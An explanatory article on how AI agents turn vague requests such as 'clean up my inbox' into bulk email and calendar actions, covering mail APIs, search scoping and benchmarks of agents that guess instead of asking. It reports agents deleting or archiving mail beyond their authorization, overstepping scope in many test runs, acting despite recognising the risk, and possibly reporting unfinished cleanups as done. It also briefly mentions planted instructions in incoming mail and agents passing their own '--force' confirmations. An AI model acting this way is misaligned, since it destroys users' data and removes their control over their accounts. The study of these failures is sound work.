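# Bulk email and calendar actions by AI agents given vague requests such as "clean up my inbox"

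## What does a request like "clean up my inbox" leave open?

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by operating other software over several steps. With access to an email account or calendar, it can search for, file and delete messages, answer invitations and cancel meetings. In *Agentic Email*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) relays reports of people who let such agents read all their mail, decide which messages to ignore, send some replies without review, and confirm or decline meetings.

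People phrase requests to these agents as they would to a colleague, such as "clean up my inbox" or "free up my Thursday". These requests seldom specify which messages or meetings the person means, or what the agent may do with them. The agent has to decide both before it can act. Because it can apply one operation to every message that a search returns (a bulk action), a wrong choice can affect hundreds of messages before anyone checks.

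### From a phrase to a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, gives the model its context (the request, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools), carries out the operations the model writes, and determines whether a person must approve them first. Each operation is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its parameters, such as a search query or a message's identifier.

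*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model picks a tool and fills in its parameters, the tool runs, and its output goes back to the model. The model then calls another tool, asks the user a question or reports that the task is complete. In a mailbox, the model might search for newsletters older than a month, get back 340 conversations, and then make a series of calls that move conversations to the trash. The mail server never receives the phrase "clean up", so the agent has to turn it into a particular tool and a particular set of messages, whether or not the user ever had a particular set in mind.

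### What a cleanup can do to a message

"Clean up" could refer to several different operations. In Gmail, most of them add or remove labels, since the inbox is itself a label. According to documentation from Composio, a vendor of connections between agents and other software, archiving a message removes its INBOX label, and marking it read removes its UNREAD label. An archived message stays in the account and still appears in searches. Adding a label such as "Receipts" leaves the message in the inbox.

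Moving a message to the trash is a bigger step, but the user can still recover it for a while (30 days in Gmail), which permanent deletion doesn't allow. Composio's *How to connect Gmail with ChatGPT* lists both a tool that changes labels and one that permanently deletes messages in bulk, bypassing the trash. The word "delete" doesn't always mean permanent deletion, since another vendor, Mazaal, has a "Delete Email" action that only moves a message to the trash. A user whose agent reports "I deleted 200 emails" can't tell from that whether the emails still exist.

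Unsubscribing stops future mail from a list but leaves old issues where they are, and a user who regrets it has to sign up again. Filters also affect future mail. Google lets users set rules that label, archive, delete or star incoming messages, so an agent that creates a filter during a cleanup is also deciding how to handle messages that haven't arrived yet.

### What the main assistants offer

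Which of these operations an agent can perform depends on the product. Google documents the actions of Gemini Spark, its personal agent, in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, and those of the assistant panel inside Gmail in *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*. Anthropic documents some of Claude's actions in *Gmail*, which includes a bare list of 24 tool names, and others in *Use Google Workspace connectors*. OpenAI documents ChatGPT's actions in *Plugins and skills* and *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*.

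| Assistant | Mail | Calendar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | Search, summarise, archive newsletters, unsubscribe from lists, draft, reply, forward | Answer invitations; schedule, move and cancel events | Google |
| Gemini panel in Gmail | Search, summarise, draft | Look up and create events | Google |
| Claude with Google connectors | Search, label, move to trash, mark as spam, create filters, send | Create, update and delete events; answer invitations | Anthropic, Anthropic |
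| ChatGPT with Gmail and Google Calendar | Find messages, extract details, draft replies | Check availability, create events | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT with Outlook | Search and read; in shared or delegated mailboxes also move, mark as read, send | Search and read; on supported shared calendars also create, update, answer, cancel and delete events, where enabled | OpenAI |

The same request can therefore have different consequences in different products. Google's examples of decluttering with Spark are archiving and unsubscribing. Claude's list of Gmail tools includes two for the trash, but none for permanent deletion and none named "archive" or "unsubscribe". Its "unlabel" tool may be able to archive mail, since removing the inbox label from a conversation amounts to archiving it. The features listed for the panel inside Gmail don't include archiving or deleting mail, so a vague request there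 can do little worse than produce a bad summary.

The range widened in autumn 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company launched "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, on 29 September and added connections to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the research preview of a similar product, Claude Duet, to 21 October. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes an agent that can send mail and sort incoming messages by priority. It is free in six countries, and its app connections are off until the user turns them on. All three companies require the user's approval for some of these actions, under rules that vary by product and setting.

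### When is a request underspecified?

She and her colleagues call a request underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine the sequence of actions the user wants. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which comes from the language of a sentence and remains wherever someone says it. Underspecification also depends on the situation. Suppose a user tells an agent that cleaning up means archiving newsletters the user has already read. If the user later types "clean up my inbox" in the same conversation, the agent can tell what to do, but someone who had not seen the earlier message could not.

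Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because hardly any request specifies every action. For example, someone who wants forty newsletters out of the inbox doesn't care which one goes first. A usable version has to count only differences the user would mind, such as the one between archiving an email and deleting it.

In their own example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or simply notifying the user, and the agent pays. They count this as misaligned even though paying is one possible meaning of "handle", because nothing in the context favoured that meaning over the others. The agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do. Like "handle", "clean up" names an end state but gives very little detail about how to reach it.

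### Goal, items, constraints

The request "clean up my inbox" leaves out three things, and an agent can get one of them right and still get another wrong.

A request like "clean up my inbox" doesn't specify what state the user would call clean. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) says he emptied his inbox every day for years, mostly by "snoozing" messages so that they disappeared and came back later. By that standard, an inbox is clean when no messages are visible, even if all of them still need an answer. He now has agents sort his email and wants a checklist of the messages that need a reply. An agent that archived everything would have met his earlier standard but would not give him that checklist. Google's suggestion for Spark, to "summarize or archive newsletters", is similarly unclear about the goal, because archiving removes newsletters from the inbox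 and summarizing leaves them there.

A user can make the goal clear without specifying which items it covers. A sample prompt in Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, for an agent that runs every morning at seven, ends with "archive unimportant emails". The action and the time are clear, but which emails are unimportant is not, and a message's sender or age doesn't settle it. An airline may send promotions and booking confirmations from the same address. A two-year-old receipt may still be needed if the tax office asks for it. Fowler points out that many password resets go through email, so some of the dullest messages in an account give access to other accounts.

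Constraints are limits on how the agent may reach the goal, such as leaving anything from the lawyer alone, archiving but never deleting, or asking before unsubscribing. They do not follow from the other two. A user may want an empty inbox, agree with the agent about which messages should leave it, and still be dismayed to find those messages in the trash instead of the archive. Users tend not to state limits that seem obvious, which makes this gap harder for the agent to fill. It can learn a good deal from the mailbox about which senders matter, but very little about a rule the user never wrote down.

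A more specific request leaves less open, though it rarely settles everything. OpenAI's *Getting started* includes a sample prompt for having ChatGPT check the last 30 days of a Gmail account and name the top candidates for unsubscribing. The prompt sets a date range and requests a list, so the user still decides what to unsubscribe from. The model has to judge which candidates are "top", but a mistake there leads to a poor suggestion rather than lost mail.

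### Why a human assistant copes

Office workers have long given assistants vague instructions, mostly without disaster. An assistant who has worked for the same boss for years remembers what happened the last time the boss said "sort out my mail", knows that messages from the pension fund matter even though nobody answers them, and asks before throwing away anything doubtful. In She and colleagues' terms, the years together are context, which makes a request that would be underspecified for a stranger fairly clear.

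A temp on the first morning has none of that history. The request leaves as much open for the temp as for any software, and only the habit of checking before discarding protects the mailbox.

An agent can acquire some of the context. Google says that Spark can draw on chats, connected apps and "skills", which are reusable instructions that a user saves. A skill that spelled out what cleaning up means would supply much of the context that a shared history provides, but somebody has to write it, and most people have never put their own rules for email into words. Siegler instead watched what his agents did, and stopped checking his inbox himself only after they had spent a few months picking out the messages that mattered to him. His agents were only flagging mail, though, where mistakes are easier to tolerate, and he still doesn't let them write replies.

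In the cycle that She and colleagues describe, the model can check with the user by asking a question at any step, but the cycle does not require it to.

### Overreach without harm

An agent that fills a gap wrongly has made a mistake even if it does no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented example. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails on its own. When she checks, she finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing she needed. The paper's test, AuthorizationBench, draws on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, and the agents tested overstepped in 19.2% of runs.

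For each case, Zhang and colleagues write down the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside it. They then judge completion and overstepping separately. Emily's agent completes the task, since it gives her a list of suggestions, but it oversteps by also deleting mail. The deletion is overreach regardless of what the messages contained, because overreach means acting on items, or with an operation, beyond what the user asked for or allowed.

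Zhang and colleagues ground this in the law of agency, which requires a person acting for another (the principal) to stay within the authority the principal has granted. Going beyond it, they argue, erodes the principal's trust and sense of control, and at work it can leave her answerable for things she never decided. AuthorizationBench cannot test the claim about trust, because that concerns how people react and the benchmark uses a simulated user. A plainer reason for the agent to stay within its authority is that the outcome depended on what was in the inbox that day. Even if Emily would have deleted the promotions anyway and the agent saved her some clicks, the same behaviour a week later might remove a contract, and she would find out only if she looked.

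An agent can also cause harm when it does only what it was asked to do. For example, a tenant might tell an agent to permanently delete every message from a former landlord, then need the one about the deposit a year later.

Unlike Emily's instruction, "clean up my inbox" sets no limit. If an agent deleted the same promotions in response to it, the wording alone would not show whether the agent had gone too far. She et al. would still object that the agent had picked one reading without support, while the method of Zhang et al. would need some outside evidence that deletion was off limits. Zhang et al. do insist that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. The same holds for a trash tool that came with a connection the user set up months ago, perhaps only to search for old receipts.

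## How does an agent turn the request into a list of messages?

To carry out "clean up my inbox", an agent needs a list of message identifiers. It usually chooses an operation and a property that stands in for "clutter", searches for messages with that property, collects the results and submits the changes in batches. It may also read some of the messages. These choices determine which messages the agent acts on and what it does to them.

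Suppose a mailbox holds 12,000 messages, all in the inbox, and 9,400 of them are more than 30 days old. The owner still needs 60 of those 9,400, including a lease, some tax receipts and the recovery codes for a bank account. Gmail has sorted 5,000 of the 9,400 as promotions, including 3 of the 60 by mistake. The owner couldn't list the 60 from memory, and no label sets them apart. The owner asks an agent to "clean up my inbox", and nothing in the context narrows the request.

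### Choosing the operation

An agent can only use the operations its tools provide, and the tools' names don't always match the words a user would choose. In *New: Agent tools and security updates for Google Workspace developers* (2026), Google announced a public preview of a server that gives agents access to its office apps. Google's *MCP Reference* lists ten Gmail tools for agents, none with "archive", "trash" or "delete" in its name. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to other software.) An agent archives a conversation by calling `unlabel_thread` with the label INBOX, and moves it to the trash by calling `label_thread` with the label TRASH. The two calls look similar, but Gmail permanently deletes a trashed conversation after 30 days if the owner doesn't restore it.

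`label_thread` applies to a whole conversation, so an agent that finds one stale message and trashes its thread also trashes the other messages in it. According to Google's description, the label also covers messages that are added to the thread later, which would include a reply that arrives next week.

Software can delete Outlook messages through an interface called Microsoft Graph, where a small change to the request makes the deletion permanent. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use JSON Batching to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items* (2026) presents a script for administrators that removes every message from twelve notification addresses. For each message, the script sends a request to an address ending in "permanentDelete", and Outlook users can't recover the message afterwards. An administrator who wants the messages to stay recoverable drops that ending and changes the request type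 from POST to DELETE. Because the request type named DELETE is the recoverable option, a model that went by names alone could confuse the two.

### Choosing a stand-in for clutter

Someone who asks for a cleanup wants to remove mail that doesn't matter to them. No server stores which messages those are, so the agent has to search by properties the server does store. Google's *Refine searches in Gmail* lists search operators for a message's age, sender, category, size and attachments, and for whether the user has read or starred it. Gmail also has an `is:important` operator, but it relies on a marker that Gmail mostly assigns by automatic prediction, so it is also a guess about what the user cares about.

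Age is probably the simplest stand-in for whether a message is still needed, and it works for most mail. A month-old delivery notice is almost always useless. Leases and tax receipts are exceptions because people keep them for years without opening them, so the messages most worth keeping can look like abandoned ones.

Selecting messages by sender works well for a shop that only sends advertising, but less well for an address that sends several kinds of mail. The script from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros checks only the sender. Notification addresses are an obvious target for a cleanup, but a user might well want to see a message like the sample in Microsoft's *List messages*, which comes from a no-reply address and has the subject line "You have late tasks!"

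An agent that selects messages by category relies on Gmail's sorting and repeats its mistakes, such as the 3 needed messages among the promotions. Unread status is harder to interpret, since a message may be unread because the user will never care about it or because the user hasn't got to it yet. Read status is just as hard to interpret, since some people leave a message they have read in the inbox to remind themselves to answer it.

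An agent can also search for words. According to Microsoft, a Graph search that doesn't name a field looks in the sender, subject and body. A search for "newsletter" would find newsletters and also a colleague's request to proofread the newsletter by Friday.

Combining several properties narrows the selection. Old, unread promotions from a shop the user has never written to are very likely clutter. But the agent is still selecting by metadata (information about a message, as opposed to what it means to the user), so it can also select important messages. The recovery codes in the example came from an automated sender months ago, and the owner hasn't opened the message since.

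### One term in a query

In Gmail, the agent writes its choice as a search query. Google's *Method: users.messages.list* describes a search method that accepts the same syntax as the Gmail search box. A cautious query for the invented mailbox might be `in:inbox category:promotions older_than:30d`, which selects 5,000 messages. Without `category:promotions`, the query selects 9,400, and the agent follows the same steps. If the agent also left out `in:inbox`, the search would include archived mail, though this mailbox has none.

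Besides acting on an unsupported reading of a request, She and colleagues describe two other mistakes: choosing the wrong tool, and filling in a parameter with a value that nothing in the context supports. If a user asked to archive mail older than a year and the agent searched for `older_than:30d`, the parameter would be wrong. If the user said only "clean up my inbox", the same search would also rest on an unsupported reading, because nothing in the request suggests selecting mail by age. Nothing in the context supports the number 30 either, even if it seems reasonable.

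A person who does the same cleanup by hand has at least one chance to notice that the search matched the wrong messages. Missive, which makes an email app, gives instructions for archiving old mail in Gmail. The user enters a query, ticks "Select All", and then clicks "Select all conversations that match this search" before archiving, with the first page of results on the screen. This is a weak check because people click through such prompts, but software that calls Gmail directly doesn't have to show anyone the results.

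Published recipes for agents sometimes leave out the check too. skills.sh's *recipe-label-and-archive-emails*, a set of instructions that an agent can load, has steps to search for matching messages, label them, and remove them from the inbox, but no review step.

In other tools, a single number limits how many messages the operation affects. On a mailing list for Google administrators, Scroggs (2026), in *Unable to delete messages in GAM7*, gives a command that trashes messages from before 2024. The command ends with a maximum number of messages to trash. Setting that maximum to 0 removes the limit, so someone who took 0 to mean "none" would trash every matching message.

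Search terms meant to protect certain messages can also fail. An agent might add `-is:starred` to exclude starred messages, but Google warns that Gmail still returns a conversation containing a starred message if at least one other message in it has no star. If the search tool for agents behaves the same way and the agent then applies `label_thread` with TRASH, the starred message goes into the trash with the rest of its conversation.

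A user can't always check a query by pasting it into Gmail. Google's *Searching for Messages* lists two differences between the search box and the programming interface. Only the search box can search across a whole thread or include mail from a user's other addresses (aliases) when someone searches for the main one. The results will often be the same, but a user has no easy way to tell when they aren't.

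### Reading the messages, or not

Gmail returns search results in pages of 100 messages by default and 500 at most, so collecting all 9,400 takes 94 requests at the default size or 19 at the maximum. Each result contains only a message ID and a thread ID. To see who sent a message or what it is about, the agent must make another request for that message.

This makes it possible to change thousands of messages without reading any of them. A model with access to Gmail's programming interface can write a short script that passes the identifiers from the search straight to the operation. The model's context then contains the query it wrote and perhaps a count, but no subject lines. The total returned with the search results is itself an estimate, so any count the agent gives the user beforehand may be inaccurate.

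The tools Google lists for agents give the model slightly more information. The search tool returns the sender, the subject and a short extract from each message, and a separate tool fetches the full text. An extract is often enough to recognise a newsletter, but it is less reliable for an order confirmation that opens with a discount on the next purchase and puts the receipt underneath.

Reading every message would avoid this problem, but it is slow and expensive. At 200 words each, the 9,400 old messages total nearly 1.9 million words, which the agent would have to read in portions. An agent may instead read a sample and apply a rule to the rest, or judge each sender once rather than each message. Both methods again use a stand-in for reading each message. A sample of 50 would most likely contain none of the 60 needed messages, and a decision about a sender applies to everything that sender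 wrote.

In Outlook, an agent can miss most of the messages it meant to clean up because results come in pages. A page holds 10 messages by default and 1,000 at most, and the agent has to follow a link in each response to get the next page. An agent that stopped after the first default page would handle 10 old messages out of 9,400 and might still report success. Microsoft Graph's keyword search also stops at 1,000 results. A listing of the whole mailbox includes the Deleted Items folder, so an agent that trashes messages and then lists the mailbox to check its work will find them again and could conclude that the deletion failed.

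Software can also limit the scope by default. When a user trashes messages by search query in iobox, a command-line mail tool, it selects at most 10 messages from the last 7 days unless the user changes those limits. It then shows how many messages it is about to trash and asks for confirmation. An agent would have to raise both limits to reach the 9,400, so the larger scope would at least be a deliberate choice.

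### Sending the changes

Once the agent has the message identifiers, changing the messages takes few requests. Google's *Method: users.messages.batchModify* describes a request that applies one set of label changes to as many as 1,000 messages, so ten requests are enough for 9,400. The whole cleanup takes 29 requests, including the 19 searches, and the version limited to promotions takes 15, so the wider scope adds little work. If the harness asked the user to approve each of the ten changes, a single approval could cover 1,000 messages, and the request would show identifiers and labels instead of the senders and subjects a user would want to see.

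When the change succeeds, Gmail returns an empty response, so an agent must keep its own record to tell the user what it archived. The script from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros writes a file listing all the messages it deleted and emails every user who lost any, but only after the deletion.

Outlook needs more requests for the same job. Microsoft's *Combine multiple HTTP requests using JSON batching* gives a limit of 20 operations per batch, which makes 470 batches for the example. The server may reject operations that arrive too fast, and a batch can return a success code even when some of its operations have failed. An agent that checks only that code could therefore report that the cleanup is finished while some of the old mail is still in the inbox. Stopping halfway through would also leave the owner with a partly sorted mailbox and no obvious way to tell which part was sorted.

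Some tools prompt for confirmation before a destructive operation, but an agent may be able to supply it. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026) is a command-line program for Google accounts, built for people, scripts and agents. Its `--no-input` option makes a command fail instead of prompting anyone. Its `--force` option confirms a destructive operation in advance, so a model can include the confirmation in the command it writes. OpenClaw recommends moving mail to the trash instead of using the program's batch deletion, unless the user wants permanent deletion. The person who sets up the program can also block selected commands altogether, which is harder for an agent to bypass.

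### Three cleanups of the same mailbox

The three cleanups of the invented mailbox below show how much the outcome depends on these choices. In the first, the agent archives old promotions. In the second, it trashes everything older than 30 days. In the third, it reads each of the 9,400 old messages and trashes those it judges to be clutter, and 1% of its decisions are wrong.

| Cleanup | Messages moved | Needed messages moved | Clutter left among the 9,400 | Where the moved mail goes |
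|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive promotions older than 30 days | 5,000 | 3 | 4,343 | Archive, still searchable |
| Trash everything older than 30 days | 9,400 | 60 | 0 | Trash, recoverable for 30 days |
| Judge each message, 1% error rate | About 9,247 | About 1 | About 93 | Trash, recoverable for 30 days |

The second cleanup, which trashes everything, makes 60 wrong decisions, or 0.64% of the messages. The third, which relies on careful reading, makes about 94. Although the second has a lower error rate, all 60 of its mistakes put something the owner needs in the trash. About 93 of the third cleanup's mistakes only leave clutter in the inbox, which the owner can quickly delete.

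The third result depends on the agent being as accurate with the 60 needed messages as with the rest. That is optimistic, because the needed messages are the unusual ones, such as a receipt from a shop that otherwise sends advertisements. If the agent misjudged one in five of them, it would lose 12, and its error rate across all 9,400 messages could still be about 1%. An agent's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the 60 it would keep.

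The first cleanup leaves more in the inbox than the user may have wanted. Its 3 mistakes each take the owner one search to fix. If the agent had archived everything older than 30 days instead of trashing it, all 60 mistakes would also take one search each to fix. For this mailbox, the choice between archive and trash matters more than the exact wording of the query.

### What else shapes the guess

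Besides the request, the harness usually gives the model standing instructions, which are directions from the vendor or the user that apply to every task. Under the strict instructions in Implexa's *Gmail automation*, an agent can move only inbox messages to a label, and it must first show them to the user and get approval. An agent with those instructions would have to guess far less when someone asked it to file old mail.

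*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such instructions. The researchers collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, cut each one off before the risky step, and had other models continue from there. A language model simulated the tools, and a run passed only if an automated evaluator gave it the top safety score. With no instruction beyond the task, the eight models compared passed 14% of the time on average. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised that to 45%. GPT-4o rose from 9.1% to 53.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 4.9% to 16.5%.

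The models date mostly from 2024, and the tasks were ones where an agent had already made a mistake, so the pass rates don't show how a current assistant would handle a mailbox. The improvement is better evidence because both versions of the prompt were tested on the same tasks. One of the group's scenarios resembles an inbox cleanup. A user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. When Tang and colleagues described such actions in the abstract and asked whether they were risky, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain why they went ahead.

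An instruction such as "be proactive" or "don't bother me with questions" presumably has the opposite effect, giving the model a reason to choose a larger scope and act without checking. Tang and colleagues tested instructions that encouraged caution, so this is an inference from how agents work. It is also an inference that such an instruction would matter most for a vague request, where little else in the context points towards a smaller scope. Either kind of instruction affects the model only while it remains in the context, and a long job can push it out.

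The other influences described here are also inferences. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions. If the user approved archiving some newsletters last month, the agent may have saved that as "the user likes an empty inbox", a note that mentions neither newsletters nor archiving. The agent could then read a later cleanup request as having a clear meaning that the user never gave it. The analysis by She and colleagues leaves out long-term memory, but they name it as another source of context that their method could take into account.

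A model chooses a tool by its name and description, so these probably affect which operation it picks. QueryPie, a vendor of tools for agents, renamed its `delete_email` tool to `trash_email`, which makes the tool's effect clearer. The descriptions in Google's list include advice to search first if the model is unsure of a thread's identifier, but no advice for when it is unsure what the user wants.

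A tool's default settings affect the scope more directly. Arcade, another vendor, has a tool for reading Gmail that leaves out obviously automated messages unless the agent asks for them. That makes sense for a summary of the day's mail, but in a cleanup it hides most of the clutter. An agent that didn't notice the setting would look for things to remove among messages that people had written to the user.

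Text in the mailbox can also influence the model, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of its context. A label called "Taxes" or "Keep" is good evidence that the user wants to keep those messages. A notice that the account is nearly out of storage might make the model favor deleting messages over archiving them, even though the user only wanted a shorter list. Anyone who knows the address can also send a message containing instructions for the agent. OpenClaw has an option to mark message text as untrusted before the model reads it, but this protection still depends on the model ignoring any instructions in that text.

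## How often do agents guess instead of stopping?

An agent given a vague request can guess the meaning and act, or it can stop and ask. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues described the risk of guessing early on, in 2023, with ToolEmu, a test that uses a language model to imitate an agent's tools so that researchers can find unsafe actions without causing real damage. In 2026, two other groups measured how often agents acted when they should have stopped, one in software operations and the other in tasks adapted from customer service, consumer apps and office documents.

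### Changing only the wording

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, clearing a build cache or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Many of the requests resemble an inbox cleanup, in that someone wants part of what has piled up removed and the wording may not specify which part.

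For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction and kept the files, the tools and the correct action the same. The versions differ in three properties:

- Intent clarity (four levels) is how plainly the user states the action they want.
- Target certainty (four levels) runs from a full, unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- Blast radius (two levels) is how far a mistake would spread. The instruction places the work either on something contained or on a shared or live system.

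Each of the 69 tasks has 32 versions (4 × 4 × 2), for a total of 2,208 prompts. Only the wording changes between versions of a task, so task difficulty can't explain any differences in behaviour between them.

Ji and colleagues scored each run by comparing the state of the system before and after it, so an agent couldn't improve its score by describing its work well. A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the intended object and did nothing else. It was an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so nobody could catch a mistake during a run.

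The group tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode, an open harness. It also tested Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model and harness | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
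| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek-V4 overstepped most often overall. It acted far more often than Haiku, but was about as likely to overstep when it did act. It also completed tasks safely most often, in 36.8% of its runs compared with about 20% for Haiku, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only finished tasks.

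### What a vague target does

Of the three properties, target certainty mattered most. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs that acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references the share fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of the runs that acted the agent changed a wrong object. (These averages lean towards DeepSeek-V4, which contributed the most runs.)

Part of that fall comes from the test's design. If "the old one" fits several objects and only one counts as correct, an agent that picks will usually pick wrong, however capable it is. Agents can also decline to pick, but the wording affected that choice much less. They acted in 70.9% of runs with a named target and in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest one. Together, these figures imply that agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs when the instruction named the target and in about 54% when it was vaguest.

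Vague intent did less harm than a missing target. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 50.9% when the request stated the action most clearly to 29.4% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out a poorly worded intention if only one object fits it, but it can't identify a missing target by acting.

Even when the request identified the target by a unique name, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the necessary scope. The equivalent in a mailbox would be an agent that finds the newsletter the user meant but deletes it when archiving would have been enough.

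Blast radius made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared or live system, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues tested only two levels of this property, so the test was weaker than those for the other two properties. Still, the effect was close to zero in all five combinations of model and harness.

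This suggests that mentioning the stakes may not slow an agent down. A user who adds "this is my work account" tells the agent that mistakes matter without saying which messages to leave alone. The safety guidelines that Tang and colleagues added to their prompts did help, but those were instructions on how to behave, whereas the blast-radius wording only described where the work would take place.

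The kind of object the agent acted on mattered more than the wording about danger. Ji and colleagues sorted the tasks into nine groups. In seven of them, the agent changes one bounded thing, such as a branch or a file, and 14.4% to 37.6% of runs went beyond the necessary scope, depending on the group. In the other two, the agent works through a shared mechanism that controls many things at once, such as traffic routing or alerting, and the shares were 59.8% and 77.2%. The 77.2% figure is based on few tasks, so the researchers treat it as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

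Archiving a conversation affects only that conversation, but a filter also applies to future mail, so it is closer to a shared mechanism. If the pattern in this study carries over to email, which was not tested, a vague request is riskier when the agent can create filters than when it can only move messages.

### When agents ask

Agents that didn't act rarely refused, and refusals made up at most 2.5% of runs in any combination. These agents usually asked a question or deferred, which is Ji and colleagues' term for stopping after writing an analysis, a plan or a report on a dry run. A language model classified these endings, and a human annotator agreed with 85 of the 100 classifications they checked.

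How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in the other, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for questions, which would make asking an obvious option.

Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode but overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of runs against 32.2%. In Codex it deferred less often and had fewer safe successes, 15.5% against 25.3%. It seems to have asked mostly in runs where it would otherwise have deferred or succeeded, while guessing about as often. The two harnesses differ in more than their tools for asking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions.

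The agents asked more often at each step from the clearest target to the vaguest. Vaguer intent didn't have the same effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the intent was clearest and 63.1% at the third level, but only 49.6% at the vaguest. The proposed explanation is that a missing target is easy to ask about. For example, an agent that sees four failed builds can ask which one the user means. When the user's whole purpose is unclear, the agent has no obvious question to ask, so it goes back to guessing or deferring.

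"Clean up my inbox" is vague about both which messages to act on and what to do with them. An agent can't list 9,400 messages and ask which ones the user meant, and the agents in this study seemed to have trouble coming up with broad questions like "what do you mean by clean up?" A question about the operation, such as whether to archive or delete, would be easier to come up with because a mailbox offers only a few operations.

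### Testing both ways of being wrong

A score for restraint also has to account for excessive caution, because an agent that refused every request would never overstep but would be useless. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using paired tasks. The benchmark has 263 pairs across 42 simulated environments, with 541 tools in total.

In each pair, one version is clear and the agent should carry it out. The other has a single change to the request, the data or the tools that makes acting wrong. There the agent should abstain, meaning that it refuses or asks for clarification without taking the critical action. An invented pair for a mailbox might be "archive the newsletters I have already read" and "clean up my Gmail". The agent has to pass both versions to score.

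An agent must pass both versions of a pair to score. An agent that always acts fails every unclear version, and one that always refuses fails every clear version, so both score 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes both versions with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, so it has to tell the two versions apart to do better.

For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues use a program to search the tool calls for critical actions and a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge from the agent's final message whether it abstained. An agent that stops halfway without explanation fails because the user learns nothing. About half the pairs involve only requests for information, and the researchers grade those on the final message alone.

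Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen models scored below 50%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the clear versions and 65.4% of the versions where it should have abstained. Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0% respectively, and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Across all the models, the average pass rate was 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for abstaining, so most of the failures came from agents that acted when they should have abstained.

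### Scores for ambiguous actions

Liu and colleagues sort the reasons to abstain into eight categories. One is "Ambiguous Action Specification", for requests with several meanings that lead to different actions. Their example is "Clean up my Gmail". The table gives each model's paired accuracy over all eight categories and in this one. The last column gives the share of ambiguous-action pairs in which the model abstained when it should have, counting only pairs whose clear version it handled correctly.

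| Model | Paired accuracy, all categories | Paired accuracy, ambiguous action | Abstained after passing the clear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 53.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 43.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
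| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 38.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 36.7% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 36.7% | 52.6% |
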